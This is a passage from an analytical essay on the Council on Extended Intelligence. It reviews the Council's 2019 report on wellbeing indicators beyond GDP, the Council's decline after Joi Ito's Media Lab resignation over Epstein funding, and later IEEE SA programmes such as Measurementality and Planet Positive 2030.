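3. They reveal the inequality and segregation that averages can hide.
4. They cover individuals, communities and societies together.
5. They count freedom, enjoyment and hope as well as the absence of harm.
6. They draw on new kinds of data and new ways to interpret existing data.

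The second feature again raises the question of weights, which the Council had left open at its launch. Rendtorff-Smith and Mansinghka do not propose any weights, but they quote an earlier commission on measuring progress, which called the choice of measures "a value judgment, rather than a technical exercise".

*The Case for Extended Intelligence* uses Canada to illustrate the first feature. Its figures match those in *Comprehensive Wealth in Canada*, a study by the International Institute for Sustainable Development that covers wealth in a broad sense, including skills, buildings, financial assets and natural resources.

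| Canada, per head, 1980 to 2015 | Total change | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | +58% | +1.31% |
| Comprehensive wealth | +8% | +0.23% |
| Human capital (skills and knowledge) | −0.4% | −0.01% |
| Market natural assets | −17% | −0.5% |

Rendtorff-Smith and Mansinghka date the GDP growth to 2009–2015, apparently by mistake. Market natural assets are minerals, fossil fuels, timber, and farmed and built-up land. GDP measures income over a period, so it includes what a country earns by selling its oil but does not subtract the oil sold.

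The example is weaker than it appears, partly because Canada's population grew by nearly half over the period, which lowers natural assets per head even where nobody has used anything up. Total wealth per head also rose, from $647,000 to $701,000, and by IISD's own rule development is sustainable if that figure is stable or growing. The UN's estimates, however, show Canada's wealth falling by 0.25% a year between 1990 and 2014, so whether its development counts as sustainable depends on the method. Adding these assets together also means pricing skills and minerals in dollars, as if more of one could make up for less of the other. Ito had objected to this kind of master currency in his manifesto.

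### Sixteen datasets with one correlation

For the third feature, Rendtorff-Smith and Mansinghka reproduce sixteen scatterplots from a blog post by Vanhove (2016), *What data patterns can lie behind a correlation coefficient?* In every plot, the correlation between the two variables, r, is 0.5. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Its square is the share of the variance that the best line explains, which here is 0.25, leaving 0.75 unexplained. The typical prediction error shrinks by only about 13%, because √0.75 ≈ 0.87.

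The plots nonetheless look very different. One is an ordinary cloud around a rising line, and another is a curve. In a third, 49 points slope downwards and a single outlier makes the correlation positive. The plot most troubling for a government has two groups, and the trend within each group runs opposite to the overall trend.

For example, three people in a poor region might earn 20, 30 and 40 thousand a year and rate their lives at 6, 5.5 and 5 out of 10, while three people in a rich region earn 60, 70 and 80 thousand and rate theirs at 7, 6.5 and 6. The correlation between income and satisfaction is 0.48 across all six people but −1 within each region. A minister who saw only the pooled figure would try to raise incomes, even though the rich region's higher satisfaction might come from its hospitals or schools.

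Rendtorff-Smith and Mansinghka overstate the lesson when they write that in each case "the real data departs wildly from the trend line". Vanhove generated the data at random with a computer program, and he says that the first two plots show just the kind of relationship that r was meant to capture. He advises drawing the scatterplot, whereas Rendtorff-Smith and Mansinghka recommend probabilistic programming, Mansinghka's own field, and cite his papers on it. They also rely on correlations themselves. They cite a 1995 study in which the prevalence of contraception was more strongly related than GDP to five of ten measures of quality of life, while GDP was related at least as strongly to the other five.

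### The research agenda and surveillance

The chapter ends with a two-part research agenda. One part, much of which needs no new data, is to build tools that help policy makers see how existing indicators relate to each other and where frameworks such as the UN goals and the OECD's Better Life Index agree or differ. Rendtorff-Smith and Mansinghka propose workshops with UN officials and with cities such as Winnipeg and Santa Monica, using spreadsheet-based software that can do hours of statistical programming in seconds.

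The other part is to develop automated assessments of individuals' mental health, psychological development and empathy. Wearable sensors would record facial expressions, heart rate, eye movements and the electrical activity of the skin. Software would infer mental health from social media and map people's contacts from their phone use. The researchers would compare the results with clinicians' assessments to learn when the automated ones are safe to rely on.

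Dow, Kidron and Shah attack the collection of these kinds of data in the previous chapter. One could defend it here because the purpose is different, and Kidron had said that purposes matter most. Volunteers in a health study are not victims of surveillance. But Rendtorff-Smith and Mansinghka ask for care with privacy mainly when they discuss aggregate phone records. They set no rules for the assessments of individuals on consent, on who may see the results or on reuse.

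Requiring strict consent would not be enough either. Suppose 5,000 volunteers share their phone records and sit for clinical interviews, and researchers use the data to train a model that detects depression from calling patterns. A phone company could then run the model on all its customers and find signs of depression that they may not have told their families about. Deleting old records would not help a customer much if the company had already drawn its conclusion. The plan as written therefore conflicts with the Council's case against surveillance. To remove the conflict, the Council would have had to restrict the use of finished models as well as the collection of data.

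### What a designer or legislator could use

The report describes a method designers can use, called "name and frame", in which the people affected by a technology describe the problem in their own words before experts write the questions. Mahmud Farooque of Arizona State University explained that critics had faulted his earlier public consultations because experts framed the problem and the public only deliberated. His team then tried a more open approach with driverless cars, and planned to use it in citizen consultations on the future of the internet. A hospital choosing scheduling software could do the same by asking nurses and patients what goes wrong before showing them any features. The Council wrote the questions for its own survey in advance, so it did not use the method there.

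The report is less useful to legislators. The gap Nemitz identifies in the GDPR is specific enough to act on, for instance by extending the duty of privacy by design to makers of hardware and software. The Council's broader demands, such as public data under personal control, would need much more work before anyone could draft them as law. The Council had also promised at its launch to produce templates for a data policy and a wellbeing indicator, but the report contains neither. A finance ministry could not work out what to measure from the report's six features of enlightened indicators alone.

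In May 2026 an independent expert group published a dashboard of indicators to complement GDP, according to the UN's *Secretary-General's High-Level Expert Group sets out a set of indicators* (2026). The dashboard has 31 indicators, according to B360's *UN proposes global dashboard of 31 indicators to complement GDP* (2026). A statistics office needs such a list before it can start collecting data. Comparing the 2019 report with the dashboard is a little unfair, though, because the expert group was working for the UN Secretary-General and had seven more years of research to draw on.

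## What happened after Joi Ito left the Media Lab

In June 2019, four months after the report came out, the Council's members met in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Describing the meeting to Tang soon afterwards, Uhl said the Council now had to put the report into practice and would start by showcasing its members' projects. It also planned to form two committees over the summer, one on strategy and one on membership. Uhl said there were about 100 members and conceded that the membership was not yet as culturally diverse as the Council wanted.

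How Tang joined the Council helps to explain that. Havens and Tang met at a Vatican conference on AI and participatory democracy, which the economist Jeffrey Sachs, another member, had organised. Havens then introduced Tang to Karachalios. Tang also met Spiekermann there and already knew Pentland. Recruiting this way brings in well-known people quickly, but most of them will already go to such conferences.

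Some members from East Asia wanted to set up a regional branch. They hoped to hold a workshop later that year and perhaps translate the report into Mandarin. Tang thought a cultural translation would matter more than a word-for-word one. Tang explained that the word used in Taiwan for "consensus" means something closer to a common understanding, whereas the English word suggests a binding agreement that everyone signs. Tang proposed that the workshop produce a glossary of such terms and translate them back into English so the Council could learn from them.

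The plan required few resources, had a definite product, and touched on a gap in the report, which included no procedure for people who disagree about a design. A looser standard of agreement could let a bank and its borrowers go ahead with a lending system that neither side would have chosen but both can live with, though it would not determine the interest rate.

Uhl did not mention the survey responses, the data policy template or the wellbeing template, although the Council had announced both templates a year earlier. The omission is a first, though weak, hint that the Council's plans had begun to drift while Ito was still there.

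### The resignation

Jeffrey Epstein, a financier convicted of sex offences in 2008, died in jail in August 2019 while awaiting trial on sex trafficking charges. On 6 September *The New Yorker* reported that the Media Lab had a closer fundraising relationship with Epstein than it had admitted, and had tried to hide it. Ito resigned as director and professor the next day, according to the Los Angeles Times (2019). MIT's president, Reif, called the allegations "deeply disturbing" and ordered an independent investigation.

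In January 2020, the law firm Goodwin Procter reported that Epstein had made ten gifts to MIT between 2002 and 2017, worth $850,000 in all, according to MIT News' *MIT releases results of fact-finding on engagements with Jeffrey Epstein*. Six of them, worth $525,000, went to the Media Lab after his conviction. Either Ito or Seth Lloyd, a professor of mechanical engineering, had driven every gift made after the conviction. Three MIT vice presidents knew about Epstein's record and allowed the Media Lab gifts as long as they stayed small and unpublicised. The lawyers found no breach of policy, because MIT had no policy on controversial donors, but they found "collective and significant errors in judgment". Some employees had unsuccessfully warned against taking the money.

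MIT News does not mention the Council in its account. The Media Lab accepted its last gift from Epstein in 2017, before the Council launched, and turned down another $25,000 in February 2019. There is therefore no sign that his money paid for the Council's work.

The resignation was more likely to hurt the Council by disrupting its staff. In 2018 Uhl was both the Council's project lead and a research associate in the Media Lab director's office, according to Bio Summit's *Andre uhl* (2018), so at least part of MIT's share of the work depended on the office that Ito had just left. Three days after he resigned, MIT put five faculty members and senior staff in charge of the lab until it could appoint a new director. They had to rebuild the lab's internal governance and culture, which left them little reason to prioritize one of Ito's outside projects.

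### What became of the promises

The Council continued for a while after Ito left, at least in name. IEEE SA still described it in the present tense when announcing a series of podcasts and webinars due to begin in January 2021. IEEE SA's *Introducing the Measurementality Series on Artificial Intelligence Systems* lists Pentland as a member of the Council's "Executive Leadership team". He was not one of the six leaders named in the 2019 report, so the leadership had changed since then, perhaps to keep a senior MIT professor near the top. In April 2021, IEEE SA's *Measurementality Podcasts & Webinars* introduced Uhl as an "Executive Member" of the Council. This is the latest known description of the Council as a working body, from nineteen months after Ito's resignation.

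The Council's website also changed. In the launch text, which survives on the MIT Media Lab's project page *Council on Extended Intelligence*, IEEE SA and "the MIT Media Lab are joining forces". By November 2025, this had changed to "MIT have joined forces" on the Council's home page. Ito was still on the list of members, but without a job title. The Council's promises had not changed.

| What the Council promised | When | Its home page in November 2025 |
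|---|---|---|
| Articles, webinars and a curriculum on extended intelligence | No date | Still a future project, though the 2019 report and four members' videos are there |
| Data policy template | No date | Still a future project |
| Wellbeing indicator template | No date | Still a future project |
| Survey responses and a follow-up report | Later in 2019 | Responses still "to come"; no later report |
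| Three "CXI in Action" programmes | 2019 | Still in the future tense |
| Videos of Sarah Spiekermann and Danielle Wood | "Soon" | Still "coming soon" |

The out-of-date home page is weak evidence by itself that the Council had stopped work, because busy people neglect websites. Havens's biographies are better evidence. In June 2019 the IEEE Standards Association introduced him as executive director of both the Global Initiative and the Council. Its current biography of him mentions his years as an actor and his public relations job but not the Council. The biography in G20 Interfaith Forum's *AI and The Planet*, written for an event in July 2026, also omits the Council. People's biographies seldom omit an organisation they are running, so the Council had very probably stopped work by July 2026.

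By 2026 few of the Council's Media Lab people were still at the lab to revive it. The MIT Media Lab's project page lists 13 people and marks 11 as past members. The label seems to refer to the lab rather than the Council, since only the two people without it, Rosalind Picard and Danielle Wood, still have posts at the lab.

Neither the Council's home page nor the Media Lab's project page has a closing notice. The Council most likely lapsed sometime after April 2021 without anyone formally ending it.

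### The same themes at IEEE SA

Meanwhile, IEEE SA kept working on the Council's themes under other names. Karachalios, Havens and the climate economist Nicholas Stern wrote the IEEE SA white paper *Measuring What Matters in the Era of Global Warming* (2020). IEEE dates it to 30 November 2020, but Havens described it that June as a few months old, so a version probably circulated early in the year. *Measuring What Matters* argues that wellbeing depends first on physical conditions such as clean air and drinkable water, and only then on happiness or mood. This makes the environment central, whereas the Council's 2019 list of features for good indicators had covered it mainly through the interests of future generations.

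Havens defended the paper's approach in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2020) by pointing to the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when people changed their behaviour within two or three weeks of being given a clear measure, such as keeping six feet apart. He contrasted this with his years in public relations, when the question every quarter was "Will we make our numbers?" and the numbers were always financial. If society can adopt new measures that fast in an emergency, he reasoned, it can adopt measures that value people and the planet as much as profit.

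The example is a good one, but it counts against part of the Council's case. Six feet is a single crude number, which Ito's manifesto had warned against, and its crudeness made it useful because anyone could check it in a supermarket queue. It also served a goal that nearly everybody shared, avoiding death from the virus. A measure of national wellbeing has to combine competing goals, without an emergency to make people agree on how.

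### Measurementality

In January 2021, IEEE SA and *The Radical AI Podcast*, which two doctoral students hosted, began Measurementality, a series that took up the same problem for designers. Havens hosted the webinars, and eight of his guests were Council members: Pentland, Kidron, Riane Eisler (an economist of caregiving), Amandeep Gill, Uhl, Benjamin Koo of Tsinghua University, Spiekermann and Karachalios. IEEE SA did not present the series as the Council's work.

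It started from a criticism of how people usually judge AI systems. According to IEEE SA, developers who focus on risk consider only how little harm a system will do, while the market's measure is how much money it will make. Profit therefore remains the goal, within a limit on harm. IEEE SA wanted designers to treat people, planet and profit as "equally represented" measures from the outset.

Suppose a company can release one of two versions of an app, and both pass its safety review. The first would earn $10 million and save each user one hour a week. The second would earn $9 million and save each user six hours. A company that maximises profit within a limit on harm would pick the first, even under a stricter safety review, as long as both versions still passed. If the company counted its users' time as a goal, it might well pick the second. IEEE SA is right that rules against harm cannot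 replace such a goal.

Equal representation does not settle the choice, however. If the company adds millions of dollars to hours saved, the first version scores 10 + 1 = 11 and the second 9 + 6 = 15, so the second wins. If it measures the same time in days, the scores are about 10.04 and 9.25, and the first wins. Somebody has to decide how much money an hour of a user's time is worth, and calling the measures equal hides that decision. The Council had left this problem of weights open in 2018 and again in 2019.

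The series also consulted the public the way the Council had. IEEE SA asked listeners how people measure success in AI today, what future they were working to build and how they would measure success in it. It planned to publish the answers in reports. The series page still gives no date for the last webinar, which was to present the results, and lists no finished report.

### Standards and sustainability

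IEEE SA finished its wellbeing standard, IEEE 7010, in 2020 and its standard on machine-readable privacy terms, IEEE 7012, in January 2026. They are the closest things to the two templates the Council had promised, but they are meant for designers, web users and websites, not for governments. IEEE had begun both before the Council existed.

Unlike the Council, a standards project has a working group with a chair, a defined document to write and a vote at the end, so volunteers can see what they are joining. Someone who had read the Council's report and wanted to help could fill in a survey. By contrast, the notes to an episode of Radical AI's *Measurementality* with Kidron and Pentland list two standards projects, one on data about children and students and the other on software agents for personal data, and include an invitation to join a working group.

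The largest later programme is Planet Positive 2030, which Havens directs. Its long compendium, *Strong Sustainability by Design*, inspired a new series of sustainability standards, IEEE 7800. Only four of the roughly 130 people in IEEE's *Planet Positive 2030 Community Member Biographies* (2024) were also on the Council's list: Havens, Greg Adamson, Edson Prestes and Cyrus Hodes. The community includes the head of Kenya's national water resources association, a member of the Gwich'in Nation who coordinates Indigenous energy projects, a teacher of classical Indian dance and a high school pupil. Academics and consultants still dominate it, but it comes closer than the Council did to including the people a technology affects.

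The phrase "extended intelligence" also remained in use at the Media Lab after the Council was no longer active. In September 2021 the lab held an invitation-only forum for business leaders under that title, hosted by Pentland, Kate Darling, the robotics researcher Cynthia Breazeal and a partner from the consultancy Kearney. The sessions covered risk, ethics and design. The invitation warned that executives who stayed on the sidelines would "lose out on the value-creation opportunities", whereas the Council had advocated putting people and the planet ahead of profit. The invitation did not mention the Council, although Pentland had recently been one of its leaders.

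### Why the Council faded

No source attributes the Council's decline to Ito's departure, and the timing allows more than one explanation. His resignation best fits what happened on the MIT side. The Council lost its best-known founder and the office where its project lead worked, with four months left in the year for which it had promised a follow-up report. It then dropped "Media Lab" from its description of itself.

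But Havens and Karachalios kept their jobs at IEEE SA, which had its own staff, money and publishing arm. If the two men had wanted to publish the survey responses, Ito's absence would hardly have stopped them. The templates had also been promised at least a year before he left, and there was still nothing to show for them.

A second explanation is that the Council asked most members for only a light commitment. Drafting a data policy that a government could adopt takes a few specialists months of steady work, and the Council never announced who would do it. The pandemic may have made matters worse from early 2020, since the Council had relied on in-person meetings in Dubai and Cambridge, though nobody involved is on record blaming it.

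The third weakness is competition from IEEE SA itself, which best explains why nobody revived the Council. Havens ran the Council alongside the Global Initiative, then took on Measurementality and Planet Positive 2030. By 2021 he could invite Kidron, Pentland or Gill to discuss measures of progress under IEEE SA's own name. Uhl had also become chair of another IEEE programme, the Earth Lab. The Council's remaining strength was bringing prominent people together, but IEEE SA no longer needed a separate body for that. Ito's resignation probably sped up a decline that these weaknesses would have caused anyway, but this is an inference from dates and job titles.

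### The founders since then

Ito returned to Japan and in 2023 became president of the Chiba Institute of Technology, a private university near Tokyo. Early in 2026 the US Department of Justice released documents that included his correspondence with Epstein. In a statement that March, Ito expressed "deep regret for the concern caused to everyone" by coverage that he called speculative, and pointed out that MIT's lawyers had already examined the matter. He would also leave a Japanese government panel, according to Reuters' *Joichi Ito, linked with Epstein, to leave Japan government panel* (2026). Digital Garage, a financial technology company he co-founded, announced that he would retire as an executive in March and leave its board in June. His university supported him and said he had known of no illegal or improper activities.

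Karachalios was still managing director of IEEE SA in September 2021, when he joined Havens and Spiekermann in a webinar on the newly published IEEE 7000 standard. Havens remains at IEEE SA. In July 2026 he spoke at a G20 Interfaith Forum event on the environmental benefits of AI and the environmental harm from its data centres and chips.
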